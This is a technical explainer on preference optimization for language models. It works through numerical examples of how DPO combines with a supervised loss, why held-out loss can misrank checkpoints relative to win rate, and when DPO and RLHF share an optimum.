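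Phi-2's answers to the same prompt were also more alike after ORPO than after DPO. The average embedding similarity among five answers was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This is consistent with SFT dominating the objective, since SFT can concentrate probability on a few wordings, as in the earlier example of ten equally good answers.

### How the balance shifts during training

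For DPO with a summed SFT term, *Rethinking DPO* gives the strength with which a gradient step pulls up the log-likelihood of the preferred answer:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$$

The DPO part shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT part stays constant. Averaging over $T$ tokens replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/T$. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a 200-token answer.

| | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
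|---|---|---|---|
| DPO pull | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0047 |
| Summed SFT pull | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT share of the total, summed | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Averaged SFT pull | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| SFT share of the total, averaged | 9% | 16% | 51% |

With summing, the run is mostly supervised training on the preferred answers from the first step. With averaging, it begins as a preference run and becomes an even mixture by the time the margin reaches 3. In general, an averaged SFT pull overtakes DPO's at a margin of

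$$m = \log\!\left(\frac{\beta T}{\alpha} - 1\right)$$

This is 2.9 for the settings in the table and 5.3 if α is 0.1. If the SFT term is summed over tokens, its pull exceeds DPO's from the start for any α above 0.05. Cho and colleagues conclude that the SFT part outweighs the DPO part by at least a factor of ten at the common settings. That holds for their summed formula, but if the SFT term is averaged over 200 tokens, DPO's pull is ten times as strong at the start of training.

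These figures concern only the preferred answer. DPO pushes the rejected answer down as strongly as it pulls the preferred one up, while the SFT term directly affects only the preferred one. In the averaged case, the upward pull on the preferred answer falls from 0.055 at the start to 0.0097 at a margin of 3, and the downward push on the rejected answer falls from 0.050 to 0.0047.

The balance between the two losses also depends on answer length if the software averages the SFT loss within each answer. Each token of a 50-token answer then gets an SFT weight of $\alpha/50$, twenty times that of a token in a 1,000-token answer. DPO's weight per token doesn't depend on length in this way, so at the same margin, short answers get more supervised training relative to preference training.

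The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to log-likelihood stays constant, but its effect on the network fades once the model has nearly memorized the preferred answer. Until then, a long combined run increasingly resembles SFT on the preferred answers and can overfit in the same way. Adding the SFT term may therefore keep the SFT loss on held-out pairs down early in the run but raise it later, as the model memorizes the wording of the training answers.

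DPO's weight on a pair can also shrink before the model ranks the pair correctly, the problem that Deng and colleagues described. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, beta is 1, the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-likelihood 3 nats higher than the preferred answer's, and training has reduced that lead to 1 nat. DPO's margin is already 2, so its weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model still gives the rejected answer the higher likelihood. An SFT term keeps training the model on such a pair, but it gives the same weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

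Yuan and colleagues propose a more selective correction. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the preferred answer's lead in log-likelihood under the trained model and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ its lead under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces it with

$$\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer, Hybrid-DPO treats that model as neutral. In the example, the weight becomes 0.73 instead of 0.12. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, ranking accuracy on evaluation pairs was 55.9 percent with DPO and 60.4 percent with Hybrid-DPO. Hybrid-DPO's answers also won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons. However, when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly disagrees with it, Hybrid-DPO pushes harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

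### A weight too small to help or large enough to take over

A small SFT weight α may not stop the preferred answer's likelihood from falling. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the starting point that Cho and colleagues use in their diagrams, and training cuts these to 0.2 and 0.001. With beta at 0.1, the margin rises to 0.39 and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517, while the SFT loss rises from 0.92 to 1.61. If α is below about 0.25, the total loss still falls even though the preferred answer's probability has halved.

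*Rethinking DPO* plots the combined loss against the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers at four weights for the SFT term. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the loss behaves much as it does under plain DPO, where pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to lower it. At 1, the loss is lowest where the preferred answer is likely and the rejected one unlikely. At 10, the SFT term dominates and drives the model far from the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue from these plots and the gradient that a weight large enough to correct DPO fully also makes the SFT term dominate the update.

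In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 100 epochs on 1 percent of UltraFeedback, roughly 600 pairs. Under plain DPO, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely. With an SFT term added at an α of 1, the probability of the preferred answers moved towards 100 percent and that of the rejected answers towards zero. Both models ended far from the reference model in KL divergence, so the SFT term changed how the answer probabilities moved but did not keep the model close to the reference.

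The dataset was as small as those in many private projects, but 100 epochs is far longer than most runs. The log-likelihoods were also measured on the training pairs. A preferred answer with a probability near 100 percent after 100 passes has been memorized, and we can't tell from this result whether preferred answers to new prompts became more likely.

Other losses protect the preferred answer without a constant supervised pull. DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only when the preferred answer has become less likely than under the reference model:

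$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = m - \lambda \max\{0,\, -\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w)\}$$

In the earlier example, the preferred answer lost 5 nats and the rejected one lost 25, which gave an ordinary margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. With a λ of 5, the DPOP margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. If the rejected answer loses another 25 nats, the DPOP margin returns to 2. This illustrates a criticism in *Rethinking DPO* that a large enough fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can still compensate for a fall in the preferred answer's.

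Bounded DPO, the paper's own method, limits that compensation. It replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the two models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With a λ of 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, however unlikely the trained model makes the rejected answer, so the rejected answer's fall counts for at most 0.69 nats. In the same example, the margin becomes about −0.43, and the 5-nat drop in the preferred answer's log-probability raises the training loss above its starting value. Cho and colleagues proved that, for a dataset with a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. On a larger dataset, the average loss can fall while some preferred answers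 drop below that fraction.

The table compares the four losses on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better.

| Training loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus SFT | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
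| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Adding the SFT loss raised the IFEval score and lowered the GSM8K score, each by less than one point. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a success rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The results are compatible with the SFT loss having no effect on quality, even though it drastically changed likelihood in the 100-epoch experiment.

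### Why the total cannot rank checkpoints

Suppose two checkpoints have these losses on the same held-out pairs, with the SFT loss averaged over tokens.

| Checkpoint | Preference loss | SFT loss | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 0.2 | Total at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.58 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Checkpoint B predicts the labels better, and checkpoint A gives the preferred answers a higher likelihood. The models are the same in each column, but A has the lower total when α is 1 and B has the lower total when α is 0.1. The order changes at an α of 0.2, which is the difference in preference loss (0.04) divided by the difference in SFT loss (0.20).

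Summing the SFT loss over tokens instead of averaging it can also reverse the order of the checkpoints. If every answer has 200 tokens, the summed SFT losses are 280 and 320, and the order changes at α = 0.001, so checkpoint A has the lower total loss at both α = 1 and α = 0.1. On 100 pairs, a difference of 0.04 in preference loss may be due to chance, but a large SFT weight can make the difference in total loss look decisive.

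An early-stopping rule that uses the total loss has the same problem. If the held-out SFT loss reaches its minimum at step 50 and the preference loss at step 150, and each curve has a single low point, the total reaches its minimum somewhere between those steps, at a point that depends on α. A developer who raises α to protect the preferred answers also makes the rule stop earlier, without having decided that earlier checkpoints produce better answers.

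Total losses from runs with different weights are not comparable. Checkpoint A has a total of 0.76 at an α of 0.1 and 2.02 at an α of 1, although the model is the same. The same applies to different preference losses. If the reference model favours a rejected answer by 10 nats and beta is 0.1, the pair's loss before any training is 0.69 under DPO and 1.31 under Hybrid-DPO. Yuan and colleagues used the lowest validation loss to choose the learning rate and beta within each method, but compared the methods by win rate.

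Plotting the supervised and preference losses separately, with the same measure for all runs, avoids part of the difficulty, but developers still have to decide what to do when one loss improves and the other worsens.

### The SFT loss as a regularizer

A loss term can be useful in training without being useful for ranking models. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Developers keep it if it improves performance on new data, but they don't choose the model with the smallest weights. The SFT term can play a similar role. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, it prevented the refusal rate from falling, which is a reason to train with it but not to select the checkpoint with the lowest SFT loss.

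Liu, Lu and colleagues made the theoretical case for this use in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). In the subtitle, they describe the SFT loss as an implicit "adversarial regularizer", and the derivation of DPO helps explain why. Preference labels determine rewards well only for the kinds of answers in the data. For other answers, many reward functions fit the labels equally well, and some assign high rewards to bad text. Training a model to maximize such a reward function moves probability towards that text, which is over-optimization.

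A cautious learner would prefer reward functions under which the best possible model isn't much better than some baseline, such as the preferred answers already in the data. Let $V(x)$ be the highest value that the RLHF objective can reach on a prompt under reward $r$, and let $y_0$ be a baseline answer. In the derivation of DPO, this highest value was $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the reward of any answer was $\beta\,g_r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The advantage of the best model over the baseline is then

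$$V(x) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_0)] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[g_r(x,y_0)] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_r(y_0 \mid x)] + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on the reference model, and the remaining term is $\beta$ times the SFT loss on the baseline answers. Adding this advantage to the DPO loss with a weight $\eta$ therefore gives the combined loss, with $\alpha = \eta\beta$. The penalty is adversarial because, among the reward functions that fit the labels, it favours the one that gives the trained model the smallest advantage over the baseline.

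In practice, when a model shifts probability to unfamiliar answers, it takes that probability from the baseline answers, and the SFT loss rises. The derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so it supports summing the SFT loss over tokens rather than averaging it. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, α is 0.1 for the summed loss. For 200-token answers, this is equivalent to an α of 20 for the averaged loss, well above the common setting of 1.

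### The guarantee and the objection to it

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the answers that a good model would give. Barla and colleagues measure coverage by a concentrability coefficient. For a policy $\pi$, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to answers, and a data source $\pi_{\text{data}}$, it is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

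A small coefficient means the data often contain the answers $\pi$ would give. In one of the paper's simulations, the data source produces three possible answers with probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The second answer is the best. A policy that always gives it has a coefficient of 1/0.93, or about 1.1, while one that always gives the rarest answer has a coefficient of about 33.

According to Barla and colleagues, the bound for plain DPO depends on the worst coefficient of any policy, which is 33 in this example, while the bound for DPO with an SFT term depends only on the coefficient of the policy chosen for comparison. With enough data, the trained model should therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other answers poorly.

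The result also assumes that the baseline is a known policy that the data cover, which means that no answer can be far more common under the baseline than in the data. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred answers as the baseline. Barla and colleagues object that this assumes knowledge of the data source, which developers often lack. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigns to them.

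The objection applies to the guarantee rather than to the SFT loss, which developers can compute from the preferred answers alone, without knowing how likely another model was to write them. Coverage of this baseline is also less of a problem than it may seem, because preferred answers make up half of the answers in a set of pairs. No answer can therefore be more than twice as common among the preferred answers as in the whole set.

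Coverage of the comparison policy is harder to obtain. If a policy always gives the same 200-token answer and the data source assigns that answer a log-likelihood of −120, the coefficient is $e^{120}$. The guarantee is informative only for policies that spread their probability roughly as the data do, or under assumptions that let the model generalize across similar answers. It also applies only to convex classes of policies that are flexible enough to contain the ideal solution, and a neural network's weights don't define a convex class.

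Barla and colleagues compared the SFT term with their own method, PEPO, on UltraFeedback. PEPO trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them assign high probability. The table gives each method's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0, at that method's best epoch. χ²PO is another DPO variant designed to prevent over-optimization.

| Initial model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO plus SFT |
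|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone. The researchers attribute the lead to the unknown data source, but PEPO also differs from the other methods in combining several models when it generates answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Their three-answer simulations test the effect of an unknown source on χ²PO, not on the SFT term. The comparison also can't show whether adding the SFT loss helped, because it has no figure for plain DPO.

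### Training with the two losses in sequence

Many developers avoid choosing α by running SFT first and DPO afterwards, which lets them judge each stage by its own measures. However, nothing keeps the likelihood of preferred answers from falling during the DPO stage. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared SFT, DPO and the two in sequence on GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

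The study's main task was to decide whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. The study varied the amount of SFT data before adding DPO.

| Training examples | Epochs | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

The smallest set produced the widest gap. Its validation loss was above the even-odds value of 0.693, although the model got almost 79 percent of the labels right. This is a sign of the same overconfidence that occurs in DPO. The runs differ in number of epochs as well as in data, but more data also helped when training time was equal. After about 15 minutes of training, two epochs on the full set gave 86.8 percent accuracy, while ten epochs on a tenth of it gave 83.3 percent.

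For DPO, Feng and Yang used the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The best validation accuracies were close together:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to nine epochs of SFT raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The validation set has about 40,000 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The researchers ran each setting once and picked the best epoch on the same set, and they treat the differences as descriptive only. Updating all the weights made a larger difference. After three epochs of SFT, full fine-tuning reached 89.2 percent, while the best version of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, reached 86.3 percent.

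DPO did well here without SFT because the two losses are almost the same on this task. There are only two labels, so their probabilities add to one. If $d$ is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the SFT loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. The DPO loss as Feng and Yang write it, without a reference model, is $\log(1+e^{-\beta d})$, which differs only in the factor $\beta$. With free text, the two answers in a pair have almost none of the total probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability doesn't automatically raise the preferred answer's. The result therefore can't show that DPO makes SFT unnecessary for a model that generates free text.

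Their other task, which does involve free text, was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The score, chrF, measured the overlap of short character sequences between the model's continuation and the original. The preferred answers were Shakespeare's lines, and the rejected ones were the model's own continuations.

| Source of the DPO pairs | Pairs | Best score | Gain over SFT |
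|---|---|---|---|
| The sonnets used for SFT | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| Sonnets held back from SFT | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| The same held-back sonnets, with up to five rejected answers each | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

Using five times as many pairs gave no gain, and the best checkpoint was the one before DPO started. The extra pairs came from the same 65 prompts and repeated the same preferred answers, so they added little information. The two small gains are no larger than the variation between sampling runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.28 in the test of the SFT model. Averaging over 20 runs reduces that noise, but the validation set contains only 12 poems. Like the SFT loss, the score penalizes a good continuation that uses different words.

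## Why a lower held-out loss need not mean better answers

Suppose the developers have unlimited held-out pairs from the same source as their training pairs. The validation loss then has no sampling error and reveals any overfitting immediately. A checkpoint with a lower loss assigns better probabilities to new labels. But users receive answers that the model writes, and the loss isn't computed on those answers.

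### A low loss can go with a wrong ranking

A low DPO loss on a pair does not guarantee that the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood. Chen and colleagues proved exactly how low the loss has to be to guarantee this. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected answer minus its log-likelihood for the preferred answer.

The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

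$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The margin is $\beta$ times the sum of $c$ and the preferred answer's lead in log-likelihood under the trained model. That lead is zero or more exactly when the margin is at least $\beta c$. A larger margin means a lower loss. The table gives the thresholds for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reference model's log-ratio $c$ | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
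|---|---|
| −10 (favours the preferred answer) | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |

At a loss of 0.40, the trained model therefore ranks the pair correctly if the reference model's log-probability was 10 nats higher for the preferred answer, and incorrectly if it was 10 nats higher for the rejected one. Gaps of this size are common because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. In pair A of the earlier four-pair table, the reference model's log-probability was 60 nats higher for the rejected answer, so a correct ranking would have required a loss below 0.0025, but the pair's loss was 0.31.

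Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually longer, which accounts for much of this. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes the effect of length, but it is unclear how to generate text from length-normalized likelihoods, so a ranking based on them may mean little in practice.

The problem is sharper with the IPO loss. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on a pair is zero when the model's log-probability margin for the preferred answer over the rejected one is exactly 5 nats higher than the reference model's. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 5 nats, a model with zero loss must therefore rank the pair wrongly.

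Under DPO, too, the model with the lowest possible loss can rank a pair wrongly, even with unlimited data. The expected loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, so that model ranks the pair correctly only if those log-odds exceed $\beta c$. If $c$ is 20, $\beta$ is 0.1 and raters prefer $y_w$ 73 percent of the time, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of 1, but a correct ranking needs a margin above 2. The expected loss is 0.582 at a margin of 1 and 0.665 at a margin of 2, so a model that ranks this pair correctly has a higher held-out loss than the model with a margin of 1, which ranks it wrongly.

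### From ranking to the answers a model writes

A wrong ranking can be harmless. Suppose a prompt has a thousand good long answers, each with a probability of 0.05 percent, and one poor short answer with a probability of 10 percent. The model ranks every good answer below the poor one, yet it writes a good answer five times as often. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a model could become a strong classifier of preference pairs and still write poor text.

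Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked which measures of a model respect preference data. They set two requirements. When the model and its competitor each give a single fixed answer, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. When the model gives many answers, each must count in proportion to how often the model writes it, and the same goes for the prompts and the competitor's answers. They proved that only the win rate meets both requirements, along with versions of it that first rescale the preference probability by an increasing function. In the notation used here, the plain win rate is

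$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the comparison model. Ranking accuracy doesn't qualify, because it weights answers by their presence in a dataset, and the model may almost never write them.

A training objective has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate, or a rescaled version of it. DPO lacks this property, partly because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. This example adapts one from Zhang and Ranganath. A prompt has three possible answers. Raters prefer A to B 80 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C 97 percent of the time. The reference model writes A and B equally often and writes C once in a million answers. The held-out pairs contain only A and B. Beta is 1, and when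 two models give the same answer, each gets half a win.

| Model | A | B | C | Held-out DPO loss | Win rate over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Early checkpoint | 60% | 40% | 0.0001% | 0.592 | 53% |
| Late checkpoint, good run | 80% | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.500 | 59% |
| Late checkpoint, bad run | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.500 | 12% |

Both late checkpoints make A four times as likely as B, which gives the lowest loss that any model can reach on these labels. But in the bad run, nine answers out of ten are C, the worst of the three. A developer who chose between the early checkpoint and the bad late one by held-out loss would pick the bad one.

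Drawing the pairs from the reference model barely changes this. About four in a million pairs of different answers would include C, and they would add less than 0.0001 to the bad checkpoint's average loss. The example is extreme, but Razin and colleagues found in experiments that DPO can produce the same kind of shift. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

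The RLHF objective does distinguish the two checkpoints, because it averages over answers that the trained model writes. With B's reward set to zero, the objective is 0.92 for the good checkpoint and about −14 for the bad one. Most of the difference comes from the KL penalty, since the bad checkpoint's divergence from the reference model is about 12, compared with 0.2 for the good one.

### Why fresh pairs don't fully repair the loss

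Developers could instead draw new pairs throughout training, with one answer from the current model and one from the comparison model. The bad answer C would appear in the pairs as soon as the model began to write it. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO would still lack win-rate correspondence. The DPO loss measures how well $\sigma(m)$ matches the raters' preference probabilities, while the win rate depends on the probabilities themselves. A model can therefore lower its loss while writing slightly worse answers.

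In their counterexample, raters prefer answer A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, and beta is again 1.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 60%, 7%, 33% | 56%, 43%, 1% |
| DPO loss on fresh pairs | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate over the reference | 69% | 70% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.87 | 0.86 |

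Model P has the lower loss, but model Q wins more often and stays closer to the reference model. Part of the difference in loss comes from pairs of B and C. Raters choose B in 60 percent of these pairs, but the implied probability is 97 percent under model Q and 15 percent under model P. Model P wrongly favors C, but its loss on these pairs is lower because it is less confident.

The differences in quality are tiny, and the case proves only that such reversals exist. But the model with the lower loss has a lower win rate and is also further from the reference model, which rules out defending the loss on the grounds that DPO gives up some win rate to stay close to the reference model.

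### How far supervised training can raise the win rate

The SFT loss on preferred answers also lacks win-rate correspondence, and its optimum falls short of the highest win rate as well. Zhang and Ranganath calculated how much a model can gain from it. Suppose that both answers in every pair come from the starting model $\pi_0$ and that SFT reproduces the distribution of preferred answers perfectly. Let $q(x,y)$ be the average probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to an answer from $\pi_0$. The win rate over the starting model is then

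$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[q(x,y)\big]$$

The formula follows from the distribution of preferred answers. An answer appears among them with probability $2q\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$, so the win rate on a prompt is the average of $2q^2$ under the starting model. Since the average of $q$ is one half, this equals one half plus twice the variance of $q$. If raters like all of the model's answers equally, the variance is zero and SFT does not raise the win rate above one half.

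If the only possible answers are A and B, both equally likely at first, and raters prefer A 80 percent of the time, $q$ is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The variance of $q$ is 0.0225, and the win rate after perfect SFT is 54.5 percent. If the raters were unanimous, the win rate would be 62.5 percent. If there were very many answers and all raters agreed on a single order, $q$ would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the win rate would be 67 percent.

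The next table gives both losses for models that differ only in how often they write A. Beta is 1.

| Probability of A | SFT loss on preferred answers | DPO loss | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 65% | 0.647 | 0.555 | 54.5% |
| 80% | 0.708 | 0.500 | 59% |
| 99% | 1.618 | 0.929 | 65% |

The SFT loss is lowest when the model writes A 65 percent of the time, because 65 percent of the preferred answers are A. The DPO loss is lowest when the model writes A 80 percent of the time, where the margin matches the raters' preference. The win rate keeps rising towards 65 percent as the model approaches always writing A. At 80 percent A, the SFT loss is higher than at the start of training, but the model wins more often than the one with the lowest SFT loss.

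All of these values are exact, so the disagreement doesn't come from noise or memorization. The model in the last row isn't necessarily the one developers should want, because it has almost stopped writing B, which one rater in five prefers. SFT trains the model to reproduce a distribution, DPO balances reward against distance from the reference model, and the win rate doesn't include that distance.

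Selecting training answers more strictly raises the limit on what SFT can achieve. In Zhang and Ranganath's general version of the theorem, the gain is the covariance between an answer's chance of selection and its $q$, divided by the average chance of selection. Keeping only the best of many sampled answers can therefore produce a larger gain than keeping the better of two, if the model's answers differ in quality.

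### When the model cannot express the preferences

In the examples so far, the model could set each answer's probability independently. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO does when no setting of the weights matches the true rewards, which statisticians call misspecification.

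With unlimited labels, DPO finds the closest match to the true preference probabilities that the model can express. It measures closeness by KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the model can express the true rewards, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs are in the data.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second answer is the best. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to

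$$\big[e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big]$$

Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. DPO's margin for the first answer over the third is $\beta\theta$, and the true difference in reward is 1.

If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO settles close to $\theta = 1/\beta$. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large beta for their general theory, but the effect in this example is the same at a beta of 1, where the numbers are easier to follow.

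| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward | DPO loss on first-versus-third pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| DPO | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 0.582 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | about −1 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 2.42 | 1.044 |

DPO reaches the lowest possible loss on these pairs and predicts their labels perfectly, but it also makes the best answer the least likely and lowers the average reward. RLHF makes the best answer more likely and raises the average reward, because it averages over all the answers the model writes. But on held-out pairs from the same source, its solution has a much higher loss than an untrained model.

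The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme, since DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third answers are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, DPO ends at a $\theta$ of about −0.43 and raises the average reward.

The reference model in this example gives every answer the same probability, labels are unlimited and optimization is exact. The failure therefore differs from the earlier one, in which a bad answer was missing from the pairs. But a model with one adjustable number is far more rigid than a neural network, and the example can't show how often real models fail this way. Uneven coverage is normal, though, because most preference datasets have only a few pairs per prompt. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the reward of each answer in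 the data so that the loss can account for preferences that the model's own probabilities can't represent.

### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same goal

If DPO and RLHF had the same goal, a lower DPO loss would at least be progress towards a model that balances reward against distance from the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they have the same goal only under a condition on the reference model. Let $\Delta r$ be the preferred answer's lead in true reward. In the notation of Chen and colleagues' theorem, the condition is that every pair in the data satisfies

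$$c < \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The optimal model for the RLHF objective changes the preferred answer's log-likelihood relative to the rejected one's by $\Delta r/\beta$. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than that, the optimal model still favours it. For example, a reward lead of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 give the preferred answer a relative gain of 10 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c = 20$ nats, the rejected answer still leads by 10. This is the same case as the earlier pair, where the model with the lowest possible loss ranked the answers wrongly.

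According to Yang and colleagues, RLHF stops at the compromise on such pairs, while DPO keeps pushing the preferred answer up without limit. But DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows, so a run may end while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, though the gap is smaller than in the reference model. Yang and colleagues call this region the undesirable solution space. When $c$ is 20 and beta is 0.1, it covers every loss between 0.127 and 0.693.

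They report that 45.5 percent of the pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies an average reward lead of 0.02. With that lead, raters under the Bradley-Terry model would choose the preferred answer just 50.5 percent of the time, so the rewards probably weren't on the scale that the condition requires. The high violation rate doesn't depend much on that scale, though. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats, and if they were roughly normal, more than a third of pairs would violate the condition even with a reward lead of 1.

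The claim about equivalence is weaker than the claim about ranking. Chen and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data contain the true proportion of raters who prefer each answer, and the model is flexible enough. Their proof places no condition on the reference model. If 73 percent of raters prefer one answer, the labels from the other 27 percent hold DPO's margin at 1, which is also where RLHF stops. DPO increases the margin without limit only when every label for a pair favors the same answer, and it then does so whether or not the pair satisfies the condition of Yang and colleagues. The condition therefore identifies pairs that the shared optimum ranks wrongly, but not the point at which the two methods begin to differ.

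Zhang and Ranganath also accept that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but this guarantees little for a run on 500 pairs. With one label per pair, the data don't contain the true preference rates, and once the model can separate the pairs, the DPO loss has no finite optimum. A model trained with LoRA may also be unable to express the true rewards. Finally, the run stops before reaching an optimum, and the theorem about the optimum can't be used to rank the checkpoints before it.

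Even a loss very close to the optimum does not guarantee good answers. In the first three-answer example, with unlimited pairs from the reference model, the good late checkpoint would be nearly optimal because the pairs would include comparisons with C. The bad checkpoint's loss would be only about 0.00006 higher, although its win rate is 12 percent and the good checkpoint's is 59 percent. A developer would need about 250,000 pairs, on average, to see C once.

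Yang and colleagues tested their account by making reference models worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, which raised the share of violating pairs to between 53 and 60 percent, and then ran DPO on the rest. Their method, a version of DPO that requires a larger margin, won 24 to 28 percent of comparisons after correcting for answer length, while DPO won 15 to 17 percent. This supports using a larger margin when the reference model is poor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the condition, because training a model on rejected answers also damages it in other ways.

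### From judged answers to intended behaviour

The win rate measures the answers a model writes rather than how well it predicts labels, but it still depends on the judge. In Zhang and Ranganath's framework, the preference probabilities come from whatever setting the developers use to collect comparisons. The win rate is the right measure for that setting, but the proof does not show that it reflects what the developers intended.

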